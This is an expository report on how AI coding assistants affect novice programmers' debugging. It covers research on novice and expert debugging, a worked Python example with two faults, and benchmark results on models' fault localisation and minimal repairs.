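# How AI Coding Assistants Change the Way Novice Programmers Debug

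## Debugging, novices and coding assistants: the background

Debugging is finding out why a program doesn't work as intended and fixing it. Spörer and Michaeli (2025), in *Investigating Debugging Processes*, report that it takes up to 40% of a professional developer's working time. Their review covers 36 studies of how pupils and students debug, and it repeats an older review's conclusion that learning to program does not by itself teach people to debug, so teachers have to teach debugging separately.

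A coding assistant is any AI tool that completes, explains, writes or repairs code. GitHub Copilot brought such tools into mainstream use after its release in 2021. A beginner whose program gives a wrong answer can now hand the whole problem to an assistant and get working code back, sometimes without learning what was wrong. Debugging involves several tasks, and an assistant's effect on how a beginner debugs depends on which of them it does.

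### Faults, failures and the five steps

Programmers use "bug" for several things. A fault is the mistake in the code. A failure is the wrong behaviour that a fault produces when the program runs, such as a crash or a wrong answer. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, places the error between the two. An error is an incorrect internal state, such as a variable holding 3 when it should hold 2. The paper calls a fault active when it causes an error and dormant when it does not, and notes that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

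*Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of lecture slides on software testing (Praphamontripong, 2026), gives the example of a function that should count the zeros in a list but starts its loop at the second item. It correctly returns 1 for [4, 6, 0] but incorrectly returns 0 for [0, 4, 6]. A faulty program looks fine unless the run reaches the fault, the fault makes the program's state wrong, the wrong state carries through to the result, and the tester looks at the part of the result that is wrong.

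From start to finish, debugging takes five steps:

1. Notice the failure. This requires some idea of what the right answer would have been.
2. Form hypotheses about the cause and test them. A hypothesis is a guess specific enough that an observation could show it to be wrong. "Something is off in the loop" does not qualify. "The count is too high" does.
3. Localise the fault, which means narrowing down where in the code it lies.
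4. Repair it.
5. Verify the repair, including in cases that nobody has tried yet.

Spörer and Michaeli divide the process differently, condensing the published models into four steps and treating repair and verification as one. The finer division is useful because researchers often measure one step without the others. In *Context-Specific Instruction*, Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025) asked 44 undergraduates to identify the faulty statement in programs that ran without crashing but gave wrong output. The students could not change the code, so the task tested whether they could locate a fault but not whether they could repair it.

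Definitions also differ on where debugging starts. *Debugging Functional Programs by Interpretation* (2024) collects several, and in some of them debugging begins only after someone has found the failure, while everything earlier counts as testing. Those definitions suit a professional who starts from a bug report. A beginner working alone often has no bug report and won't look for a cause without first noticing the failure, so noticing it should count as part of debugging.

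Even experts often have to return to earlier steps when debugging. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) found that in 9 of 17 debugging tasks, the programmer tested a first fix and then had to revise their understanding of the program.

### A worked example

Suppose an assignment asks for a function that returns the mean of all scores at or above a cutoff. A student writes this in Python:

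```python
def passing_mean(scores, cutoff):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score > cutoff:
            total = total + score
        count = count + 1
    return total / count
```

The function has two faults. The first is the misplaced count. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to an `if`, and the line that increases the count sits outside it, so the function counts every score, including those below the cutoff. The second is the strict comparison `>`, where the assignment calls for `>=`. Both are ordinary beginner mistakes. Straubinger, Greller and Fraser (2025) list boundary errors and misplaced code among the common ones in *Sojourner under Sabotage*, and the first level of their debugging game breaks a program by changing `<=` to `<`.

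Given the scores 40, 60 and 80 and a cutoff of 50, the function should return 70, the mean of the two qualifying scores, but it returns 140/3, about 46.7. A student can notice this failure without working out the right answer, since the mean of scores that are all at least 50 cannot be below 50.

The result is a total divided by a count, so at least one of those two numbers must be wrong. Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, a textbook chapter, recommends keeping a logbook of each hypothesis, what it predicts, the experiment, the observation and the conclusion. For this failure the logbook would have two entries:

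| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is wrong | The total is not 140 | Print the total before the last line | 140 | Rejected |
| The count is wrong | The count is not 2 | Print the count before the last line | 3 | Confirmed |

A count of 3 means that the function counted the 40. Only one line inside the loop changes the count, and it is outside the "if". Indenting that line four more spaces fixes the bug, and the function now returns 70. Nearly all the work came before the edit, which is typical. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller describes tracing the chain from fault to failure as the main part of debugging.

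Rejected hypotheses are useful too. In Zeller's example, a sorting program receives 11 and 14 and prints 0 and 11. The obvious hypothesis is that the sorting routine is faulty. However, the data is already wrong when it reaches that routine, so the search moves to the calling code, which passes a list length that is one too large. Zeller corrects the length and gets the right output, but warns that this does not yet show the program to be correct.

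The warning also applies to the student's function. For the scores 50 and 60, the repaired version returns 60 instead of 55 because the strict comparison drops the 50. The logbook is easy to misread here, because finding that the total was right for the scores 40, 60 and 80 is much weaker than finding that the code computes the total correctly for all scores.

| Scores (cutoff 50) | Correct answer | Original function | After moving the count |
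|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 40, 60, 80 | 70 | 46.7 | 70 |
| 50, 60 | 55 | 30 | 60 |

A student who tries only 60 and 80 sees nothing wrong, because no score falls below the cutoff and none equals it, so both faults stay dormant. A student who tries 40, 60 and 80, moves the count and stops at the sight of 70 hands in a function that is still faulty. Straubinger and colleagues guard against exactly this in their game: once a player's repair passes the visible tests, the game runs hidden ones. (There is a further gap. If no score qualifies, the repaired function divides by zero and crashes, and the assignment does not say what should happen instead.)

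Anyone who reads the code carefully would suspect the misplaced count, because it makes no sense to divide the sum of some scores by the number of all scores. The strict comparison looks reasonable, and is wrong only because the assignment says "at or above", which appears nowhere in the code.

The programs that Zhang and colleagues gave their students were much longer than eight lines, ranging from 157 to 3,954, and printing two variables does not help much in programs of that size.

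### Completion, chat and agents

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) sorts coding assistants into three generations: code completion, chat and autonomous agents. The generations differ in how much of the program the assistant works from and how much it does before the user has to act again.

| Form | What it works from | What it returns | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|---|
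| Completion | The code around the cursor | A suggested continuation, from a few characters to several lines | Accepts or rejects the suggestion, runs the program, does the debugging |
| Chat | The user's question, plus pasted code or files from the project | An explanation, new code, or both | Notices and describes the failure, judges the answer, applies the change, checks it |
| Agent | A task in plain language, the project's files, and the output of the programs it runs | Edited files and usually a summary | States the task, reviews the edits, decides whether the result is acceptable |

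While the student is still typing the function, a completion tool might suggest `count = count + 1` as the next line, with the right or wrong indentation. The tool does not run the function, so if the student accepts a wrong suggestion, it stays in the code until they notice a failure.

The student can paste the function into a chat assistant and say that it returns 46.7 but should return 70. The student has noticed the error, and the assistant can explain it, locate the fault and write the repair. Whether the answer also deals with the strict comparison depends on what the student typed. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) suggests that current models are close to the accuracy ceiling at locating faults. However, skill at reading code does not reveal a requirement that the student left out of the prompt.

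A coding agent can go through all five steps by itself. It plans, edits, runs the program, looks at the result and revises, repeating until a stopping condition holds. If that condition is "returns 70 for 40, 60 and 80", the agent can stop where the hasty student stopped. *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes the user's role as changing from driver to reviewer. Some users skip the reviewing too, which is called vibe coding.

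Product names are a poor guide to which form of assistant a study tested, since "students used Copilot" can mean quite different things in 2022 and in 2026. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from spring 2025, classed GitHub Copilot as a tool that cannot act autonomously. A year later, Naboulsi reported that it had an agent mode with multi-file editing and terminal access. Chat assistants can also do more than before. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,579 chat sessions from Cursor and Copilot, where the assistants could edit several files at once, run commands and inspect a running program. ChatGPT in a browser window, given one pasted function, can do much less.

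In all three forms, the user can end up responsible for code that the assistant wrote. Spörer and Michaeli note that debugging another person's code takes additional work because the programmer first has to understand it. The student who wrote the eight lines already understands some of the code, such as what the variable `count` was for.

### Who counts as a novice

In this report, a novice is someone in a first university programming course (usually called CS1) or with similar experience. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) describes expertise as experience that a person has internalised, through feedback, into concepts and ways of deciding. Novices, who lack this expertise, can apply the rules they have learned to basic situations, while more experienced people recognise recurring patterns. For example, when a program calculates a mean that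 is too low, an experienced programmer may immediately suspect that the count is wrong, while a CS1 student may not yet be sure what the code's indentation does.

Researchers do not use the word "novice" consistently. The 21 "novices" in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* were new to object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, but had programmed for about five years on average. Chen and colleagues studied 20 people who were novices only at using agents. All of them used Copilot every week, and most had three to five years of professional experience.

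An experienced developer who picks up an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) lacks facts, such as what a function expects and returns, but already knows how to doubt a result, print a variable and try a boundary case. An assistant that supplies those facts meets the developer's need fairly precisely. A CS1 student also lacks the debugging procedure, and the same answer may replace the practice that would have taught it. Results from experienced developers can suggest what to look for in novices, but they cannot substitute for a study of novices.

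*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* observes that previous experience does not necessarily give an advantage when a technology is new to everybody. Directing a coding agent was new to everybody in 2025, so professionals and students may have been closer in that one skill than their years of programming imply.

### Debugging with an assistant, and without one afterwards

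How well a novice debugs with an assistant and how well that novice later debugs without one are separate questions. Much of the confusion about AI in programming courses comes from using evidence about one to answer the other. A student with an agent may have a correct `passing_mean` within a minute, but that is very weak evidence of whether the student could find a misplaced line in an exam.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately, but then scored much lower on questions about their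 own code.

Each student had taken a quiz on web programming beforehand. Higher scorers tended to make better games among the chatbot users, but not among the agent users. Nearly all the agent users made good games, so an instructor who graded only the games would have learned very little about which of them could program.

These results do not yet answer the question about novices. The students had been coding for more than five years on average. In the follow-up task, where they had to extend their own program, everyone had the limited chatbot (the agent users switched to it after a five-minute warm-up), so nobody worked unaided. Balepur and colleagues measured how well students understood their own code, which they distinguish from learning a skill that carries over to other code. A direct test of unaided debugging would give CS1 students unfamiliar faulty programs and no assistant, and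 compare students who had practised with an assistant against students who had practised without one.

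## How novices debug without AI

Measuring an assistant's effect on debugging requires knowing how novices debug without one. Researchers have studied debugging since at least the mid-1970s, in groups as different as working COBOL programmers, university students writing LISP, and 12-year-olds in their first year of Python. Despite these differences, several of these studies found that people who debug badly either hold on to their first idea for too long or start editing before they understand the program.

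### Experts are quicker to drop a guess

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, recorded 16 programmers thinking aloud while they looked for a fault in a COBOL program that printed a sales report. All 16 worked for the same government computer centre in Brisbane, so even the novices were professional programmers. Michaeli and Romeike (2019) group this study with two other comparisons of experts and novices, by Gugerty and Olson and by Nanja and Cook.

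Vessey had deleted a single line, which reset a flag (a variable that records whether the program has just moved to a new branch or customer). Without that line, the report repeated numbers that should have appeared once per group. The programmers received the code, some of the input data, and both the correct and the incorrect output.

Vessey identified experts by how they debugged rather than by years of experience. She counted how often each person switched between activities, went back to re-examine the problem or jumped to another part of the program, and classed the eight who did so least as experts. The programmers' managers had also classified them, mostly by length of service, although the fastest programmer had been in the job for two weeks. Vessey's classification explained 73.7% of the variation in debugging time, compared with 36.1% for the managers'.

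On average, the experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds and the novices 28 minutes 3 seconds. In this study, novices were the people who kept going back over the same code, which naturally takes longer, so some of this gap is to be expected. How the two groups used their guesses is more informative.

Nine of the 16 said aloud what they thought was wrong, and they made 19 guesses between them. Only one person, an expert, guessed that the flag was the problem. Vessey found no sign that experts make better first guesses, although other studies had suggested they do. The experts cared less about their guesses and kept reading. Four of the novices were so sure of an early guess that they failed either to work out how the program was organised or to evaluate the change they proposed.

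All five people who proposed wrong repairs were novices. Two of them kept changing the program, hoping something would eventually work, and relied on the researcher to tell them whether it did. Another novice found the fault after 13 and a half minutes but needed 25 more to convince himself, because he still didn't know how the program worked.

This was a small exploratory study of one program, and Vessey presents its conclusions as propositions for further testing. But it suggests that a programmer can have a wrong idea about a fault and still debug well, as long as the idea doesn't stop them from noticing evidence against it.

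### Finding a fault and fixing it are different skills

Katz and Anderson (1987) ran four experiments with students debugging LISP programs. The students' main difficulty was finding bugs, and they could usually fix the ones they found. How they searched affected which lines they looked at, but made little difference to whether they could tell that a line was wrong or correct it.

The students also searched their own programs differently from other students' programs. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* reports a similar difference among professionals. Developers who knew a codebase well mostly traced the program forwards from a known input. Those who knew it less well relied more on tracing backwards from the failure, which let them rule out large areas without reading them closely. One developer described debugging unfamiliar code as "a lot more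 of an archaeology". The comparison rests on seven people's estimates of how well they knew their code, so it is suggestive at best.

Katz and Anderson's students knew LISP reasonably well, and their mistakes were mostly slips they were unlikely to repeat. This helps explain why they could fix a faulty line as soon as they saw it. Many beginners don't know their language that well. Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly (2021), in *Analysis of a Process for Introductory Debugging*, gave students paper exercises that pointed them to a bug's symptoms and asked them to suggest a cause. Most students could infer the likely problem from one failing test, but they were much less able to say where it was in the code or how to fix it. Such a student would say that the `passing_mean` function counts scores it shouldn't, but would be unable to point to the line that does it.

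Other students can find an error but not fix it. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (Gale and Sentance, 2025) cites a study of CS1 students by Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2005) in which this was true of two thirds of the "good programmers". That is nearly the reverse of the LISP result. Which step is harder most likely depends on what a student knows, so anyone who claims that novices struggle with finding errors, or with fixing them, needs to specify which novices. The study also means that instructors can't assume that students who can write programs can also debug them.

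Perkins and Martin (1986) have a useful name for what is missing. They call a beginner's knowledge fragile, meaning "partial, hard to access, and often misused", and Gale and Sentance set out the four forms it takes. Each could produce a fault in `passing_mean`, or keep one there:

| Kind of fragile knowledge | What it means | How it could look in `passing_mean` |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | The student has only half understood a concept | Knows that an `if` needs an indented line below it, but not that indentation decides which later lines belong to it |
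| Inert | The student knows something but doesn't recall it when needed | Can explain `>` and `>=` in a quiz, but never thinks of the difference here |
| Misplaced | The student uses something in the wrong place | Puts a colon at the end of a line that only adds to the count |
| Conglomerated | The student combines several elements in an invalid way | Writes `if score > or = cutoff` |

Inert knowledge makes debugging ability hard to measure. A student may know everything a repair requires and still fail, yet a small hint may be enough to produce a correct fix. An observer who saw only the repair could not tell how much of it came from the hint.

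University students can still find and fix some bugs when their knowledge is fragile. For *Debugging: The Good, the Bad, and the Quirky*, Zander, Simon and colleagues studied 21 students taking a second programming course at seven universities in the United States and Britain. The students first wrote a solution to a typical introductory problem, then debugged a version that ran but contained logic errors. Many of them found and fixed bugs by tracing the code, printing values or commenting out (temporarily disabling) parts of the program. They had an advantage over students debugging unfamiliar code, because they had just solved the problem themselves and knew what the program was meant to do.

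Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues also wrote a larger account, *Debugging: finding, fixing and flailing*, which applied a modified form of Katz and Anderson's study to novice Java programmers. Gale and Sentance interpret the research on CS1 students, including a 2023 think-aloud study by Whalley and colleagues, as showing that these students trace code and print values more often than school pupils do. But they also make speculative changes to code that they don't understand, and the less successful students may do so more often.

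### Why the order of the search matters

Suppose a program runs 16 lines in order, each using the result of the line before. The final answer is wrong because exactly one line is faulty, and no line looks more suspicious than any other. A student who checks single lines in random order might find the fault on the first check or the sixteenth. The average is (1 + 2 + … + 16) / 16 = 8.5 checks. (It drops to about 8.4 if the student realises, after clearing 15 lines, that the last one must be faulty.)

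A student who prints the intermediate result after line 8 does much better. If the value is already wrong, the fault lies in lines 1 to 8. If it is still right, the fault lies in lines 9 to 16. Each probe of this kind rules out half of the remaining lines, so the number of suspects goes from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, and four probes are always enough. With a fault in line 11, the search runs like this:

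| Probe | Value at that point | Lines still suspect |
|---|---|---|
| After line 8 | Right | 9 to 16 |
| After line 12 | Wrong | 9 to 12 |
| After line 10 | Right | 11 and 12 |
| After line 11 | Wrong | 11 |

Halving saves a few minutes on 16 lines. The saving grows quickly with length, because doubling the program adds only one probe. Zhang and colleagues gave their students programs of 157 to 3,954 lines. Under the same assumptions, halving would need at most 8 probes for the shortest and 12 for the longest, while checking one line at a time would take an average of 79 and nearly 2,000.

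The method also works on a program's input. A course reading from MIT gives the example of a function that should return the most common word in a text but returns "e" for the complete plays of Shakespeare. It recommends trying half of the plays to see whether the failure persists. Professionals can also apply the method to a project's history. One developer in the grounded theory study, who was working on more than a million lines of operating-system code, used git bisect to look for the change that had introduced a bug. The tool repeatedly tests a version from the middle of the remaining history.

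The assumptions behind the count fail in real programs in several ways. The most serious problem for a novice is that a probe helps only someone who knows what the value should be at that point. Printing the count in `passing_mean` was useful because the correct value was known to be 2. A student who can't work out what to expect after line 8 can't tell whether the printed number is right.

Lines are also rarely equally suspect. If one line out of 16 has a 50% chance of containing the bug, checking it first and then repeatedly halving the rest takes about three checks on average instead of four. Each check should split the probability evenly, which means splitting the lines evenly only when nothing is known about them. An expert who goes straight to an odd-looking line may therefore be searching very efficiently, even though it looks like a beginner's hunch.

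The example also assumes a single fault, in one line, that every run exposes. `passing_mean` has two faults, and many runs don't expose the strict comparison. In Vessey's program, the fault was a missing line. Loops run the same lines repeatedly, so "after line 8" may mean a hundred different moments. A program with a syntax error (a violation of the language's grammar) doesn't run at all, so the programmer can't probe it.

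*Debugging Functional Programs by Interpretation* describes an ideal in which the programmer repeatedly narrows the search for a bug. In the usual case it describes, the tools may cover only part of the program, or the programmer may have a hunch but no way to express it as a command. The programmer then gives up on the tools, adds a few print statements and wastes an afternoon.

Students struggle to find even a single fault. Zhang and colleagues told students that exactly one statement was wrong. After one session, only 20–44% of students in three of the four groups identified it correctly, and they took about half an hour. In the fourth group, whose instructions included worked details from the code, 80% identified it, which suggests that courses can teach systematic debugging.

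### Small edits and many runs

Gale and Sentance's study of school pupils gives the most detailed account of what novices do between one run of a program and the next. They gave five short Python programs to 73 pupils, who were aged about 12 to 14 and had been learning Python for at most a year. They told the pupils what each program should do and how many errors it contained, and instructed them not to collaborate or ask the teacher for help. The editor saved a copy of the program every time a pupil ran it.

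The pupils made 322 attempts, 44% of which ended with a correct program. Eight pupils solved every exercise they tried, while 26 solved none. The schools were relatively high-performing, so the failures are unlikely to be due to weak pupils.

In most attempts, pupils ran the program before editing it, at a median of 17 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the task and the code. They usually got an error message with a line number, and 97% of them at some point made their first change on that line. This is a sensible approach, but it can fail when the fault is on a different line. In one exercise, the program stored a number as text on line 2, but the error message pointed to line 4, where the program first tried to compare that text with a number. Just over half of the pupils who tried the exercise made useless changes to line 4.

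The edits were tiny, with a median difference of two characters between two versions. Although 90% of pupils fixed something, 95% added a new error and 45% undid a correct fix. Some of the added errors were slips that pupils repaired one run later, but in 23% of attempts, a pupil introduced a syntax error and never removed it.

Perkins and colleagues described this style in the 1980s in children learning LOGO and BASIC. They distinguished stoppers, who give up at the first difficulty, from movers, who keep changing and running the program without pausing to think. Tinkerers are movers who make one small change after another. A small change followed by a careful look at the result is a reasonable experiment, but tinkering becomes a problem when the changes pile up and the pupil no longer knows which of them helped.

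Some repairs removed the error message but left the program wrong, and a beginner who treats the message as the problem will stop there. One program contained a stray quotation mark after the word `volume` in its last line. Fifteen pupils first added a matching mark in front of the word, which removed that error message, but the line would then print the word "volume" instead of the number. Another pupil replaced a variable that the program used too early with its current value, 25, which works only until somebody changes the value. Across the study, pupils introduced a logic error while fixing another kind of error in 182 attempts, and 68% of those attempts ended with the program still logically wrong.

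In the study, 67% of all runs were of a program that the pupil had not changed since the previous run. For programs that were still broken, the median gap between such runs was about a third of a second, so many of them were probably just repeated clicks on the button. Most of the repeated runs of working programs came from an exercise that picks rock, paper or scissors at random, where running the program again can show something new. The 67% figure is good evidence that pupils weren't reading the output closely, but it doesn't show that they spent two thirds of their time on pointless runs.

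Gale and Sentance say that their logs record what pupils did, not why they did it. A pupil might make a two-character edit after careful thought or without any clear idea. The speed of the edits makes a lack of thought more plausible in many cases, but researchers could only be sure by also asking pupils what they are thinking.

### Professionals speculate too

Experts mostly don't meet the high standard of the logbook in the worked example, so it would be unfair to mark novices down for missing it.

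The grounded theory study followed 12 professionals through 17 debugging tasks totaling about 11 hours. Seven worked on their own projects while a researcher watched, and five had streamed their work online. They voiced vague possibilities, such as a "connection issue", and used them to decide where to look next, but none stated a formal hypothesis. They tried to learn as little about the code as they could, since nobody can read all of a very large system.

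In interviews, by contrast, developers often say that they form and test hypotheses. According to the paper, both accounts are partly true, because developers do have something like hypotheses in mind, but these are often too vague or too numerous to test. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 12 people debugged the same performance problem. Observers counted 832 fifteen-second stretches of inspecting source code and only 79 of stating or testing a hypothesis.

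A professional's speculation differs from a pupil's tinkering mostly in what each does with the guess. The professionals spent an average of 57% of their time working out what was going on, 13% on the fix itself, 18% checking the fix, and the rest reproducing the failure. One developer had four possible causes in mind for a bug but pursued none of them at first, working through the program in order from the web page down to the server so as not "to jump to conclusions". The pupils usually put their guesses straight into the code. This fits what Vessey saw in 1985, when the experts' guesses were no better than the novices' but did less damage.

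Experience sometimes allows a shortcut. Another developer recognised an error message that junior colleagues had been unable to resolve, immediately attributed it to mismatched library versions and found the solution with one web search. A novice who tries to diagnose an error that quickly without similar experience is guessing.

Professionals also fall back on trial and error when they can't get information. One who had to diagnose a slow web page without access to the underlying code complained of having to "go by intuition" and had not solved the problem when the session ended. A beginner with fragile knowledge may be in much the same position even with all of the code on the screen.

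These observations are limited because people who think aloud for an audience may work more carefully than usual. A few of the developers also used AI tools to explain or look up code, although the researchers excluded streams in which AI did most of the debugging. Even so, the observations suggest that strict hypothesis testing is the wrong standard for novices. A fairer standard is whether a novice gathers some evidence before editing, gives up a guess when the evidence contradicts it, and checks the repair, all of which a student can do without writing down a hypothesis.

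### Handing the problem to the teacher

The pupils in the Python study worked alone because the researchers told them to, but in an ordinary lesson many would have asked the teacher for help. *The Hands-Up Problem and How to Deal With It* (Gale and Sentance, 2025) reports interviews with nine secondary school computing teachers, seven of them in England, about debugging in their classrooms. The teachers described pupils who ask for help as soon as an error appears, or shortly afterwards, and then generally stop working on the problem until the teacher arrives.

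One teacher estimated that at least half of the class asks for help "all the time". Another said that a teacher with 25 pupils may have 25 programs to debug in a single lesson. Several teachers blamed a lack of resilience or motivation, and one said that pupils just want the answer. Gale and Sentance suggest a more sympathetic explanation, which is that a pupil whose working memory is full has no capacity left for debugging, so asking for help is reasonable. They also note that pupils who raise a hand must have some motivation, because those who had stopped caring wouldn't ask.

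The teacher's reply to a request for help affects how much of the debugging the pupil does. One teacher begins by asking what the program should do, what it does now and what the pupil has already tried. These questions leave nearly all of the work to the pupil and don't require the teacher to understand the code. Another tells frustrated pupils to look at a particular line, which spares them from finding the bug but still leaves them to fix it. Some teachers give the solution. One won't help at all until the pupil has made an attempt. Teachers who used such methods to encourage independence tended to be more confident and experienced, and they reported that their pupils came to rely on them less.

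Nine volunteers with an interest in education research are not a representative sample, and they gave recollections, not measurements. The interviews also took place in late 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. But the habit predates ChatGPT, since Gale and Sentance point to similar reports from teachers in 2015 and 2019.

For school pupils, comparing a novice who has an assistant with one who debugs independently can exaggerate what the assistant takes away, because many pupils were already handing over the diagnosis, and sometimes the repair, to a teacher. In such a classroom, an assistant changes how long the pupil waits and how much of the work the reply leaves to the pupil. University students, as Fitzgerald and colleagues note, typically debug outside the classroom and often alone, so for them, working without an assistant may mean working without help.

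## What a coding assistant does when it is given a bug

A coding assistant usually starts from whatever the user typed or pasted, which may be any combination of the code, an error message, a description of the symptom, and the text of the task. It has to infer the rest, whereas a teacher can ask the student what the program should do and what it does now.

### From the prompt to the reply

An error message is easy for an assistant to use, because it names the kind of failure and usually a line. The `passing_mean` function from the worked example gives no such message for the scores 40, 60 and 80. It returns 46.7, so the student has to describe the symptom. How much the assistant can work out depends on the prompt:

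| What the student supplies | What follows from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The function alone | The name suggests a mean of the passing scores, so the count should leave out the others | Whether a score equal to the cutoff passes, and what to return if no score does |
| The function, plus "returns 46.7 for 40, 60 and 80, should be 70" | The same, plus one case for checking a repair | The same two points |
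| The function, plus the assignment text | The comparison should be `>=` | What to return if no score qualifies |

A chat assistant replies with text that the student has to paste in and run. An agent runs the function itself, checks whether an edit has changed the result from 46.7 to 70, and tries again if not. It may also find the assignment sheet in the student's folder, which a chat window would not contain.

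Running the program does not show whether a score equal to the cutoff should be included, though. If two versions of the function both have the count in the right place, but one uses `>` and the other `>=`, they behave identically on every list that doesn't contain the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50 and scores of 50 and 60, the first returns 60 and the second 55, and both look like reasonable means. An agent that tries this case will learn that the versions differ, but not which one the teacher wants. It may guess `>=`, since a student who reaches the pass mark normally passes. That guess would be right for this assignment, but not for one that said "above".

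### Finding the fault

Current models find nearly every fault in a short program when they are given a precise description of the task. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, from October 2026, made 610 faulty programs by planting one fault at a time in 144 correct Python solutions to LeetCode exercises (short algorithm puzzles). Each fault changed one expression on one line. The faults included off-by-one numbers and altered comparison operators, like the one in `passing_mean`.

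Because the models may have seen these exercises in training, the researchers also created another 3,022 programs by rewriting the faulty ones in ways that preserved their behaviour, such as renaming variables, adding dead code or restructuring loops. They asked three models to name the faulty line: OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and Qwen 3.8, which anyone can download.

| Model | Original programs, source code only | Rewritten programs, source code only | Rewritten, tools optional | Rewritten, tools encouraged |
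|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |

On the original programs, Sol 6.1 needed about five seconds and less than a third of a cent per fault.

Agents could write and run short scripts, called probes, or use an interactive debugger, which pauses a program and lets the user step through it line by line. When the tools were optional, agents used the debugger in only 0.2 to 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran a probe instead, while Luna 6 answered from the source code alone in 88% of runs. A student watching would see very little of the step-by-step search that a debugging course teaches.

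Many of the remaining mistakes came from double negations in the conditions of some rewritten programs. These conditions look odd but work correctly. In around 70% of the new errors that Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 made on those programs, the model misidentified one of these conditions as the bug. Running the code shows that the condition is fine, which probably explains why the tools helped most there.

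These figures come from very favourable conditions. The original solutions had a median length of 8 lines for easy exercises and 19 for hard ones, the task descriptions were complete, and the prompt stated that there was exactly one bug. According to the paper, its results do not carry over directly to projects with many files, incomplete specifications or faults that span several statements. A student's program can easily have two faults and a one-sentence task description.

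Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, all now old, on mistakes that people had made. One of the three collections of programs came from an internal teaching platform at Beijing University of Chemical Technology, so it could not have been in the models' training data. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 did best. Accuracy fell as problems got harder in the other two collections, but the top models remained accurate on the Beijing programs. Some models wrote such long explanations that the fault was hard to find in them. The Beijing collection includes only programs one line away from a correct version, so it too provides little evidence about beginners' messier code.

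### Repairing the function or replacing it

A model that has found the fault may still rewrite the whole function. Here is a minimal repair of `passing_mean`:

```python
def passing_mean(scores, cutoff):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score >= cutoff:          # changed
            total = total + score
            count = count + 1        # changed
    return total / count
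```

And here is a replacement:

```python
def passing_mean(scores, cutoff):
    passing = [s for s in scores if s >= cutoff]
    if not passing:
        return 0
    return sum(passing) / len(passing)
```

The minimal repair and the replacement both give the right answer for every list of scores in the worked example. The minimal repair changes only the two faulty lines, so the student can ask what was wrong with each. The replacement removes `count` and changes the whole body, so comparing it with the original doesn't help the student find the mistakes. It also uses a compact list notation that a CS1 student may not have seen, and it returns 0 when no score qualifies, a case the assignment doesn't cover.

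*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how far models go beyond the minimal repair. It plants up to four independent faults in a correct program and records the smallest repair for each. Suppose there are k faults, the smallest repair of fault i takes Eᵢ lines, and the model edits M lines in total. To score fault i, the benchmark repairs all the other faults with the known fixes, applies the model's own edits for fault i and runs the tests. Fᵢ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Then:

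precision = (F₁E₁ + F₂E₂ + … + FₖEₖ) / M

recall = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ) / k

Precision is the share of the model's edits that the repair needed, and recall is the share of faults that it repaired. For `passing_mean`, where each fault takes one line to fix, the formulas give:

| Repair | Lines edited | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the count but keeps `>` | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
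| Minimal repair | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Replacement | 7 | At most 2/7, about 0.29 | At most 1 |

The benchmark's published scores use a more lenient precision, which gives each fault an allowance of one or two extra lines. (In a function this short, the allowance could hide most of the rewrite.) These are some of the main results:

| Model | Type of fault | Precision | Recall | Programs passing all tests |
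|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-line | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Single-line | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Single-line | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-line | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-line | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-line | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex pass the tests about equally often, but far more of GPT-5.1-Codex's edits are unnecessary. The single-line set leaves out 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly, so its scores understate how well models repair easy bugs.

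All of these models had instructions to make minimal edits. Without those instructions, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 40 percentage points. A student who types only "fix this" gets this less precise behaviour. Letting models try again with the test results raised their pass rate but not their precision. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision.

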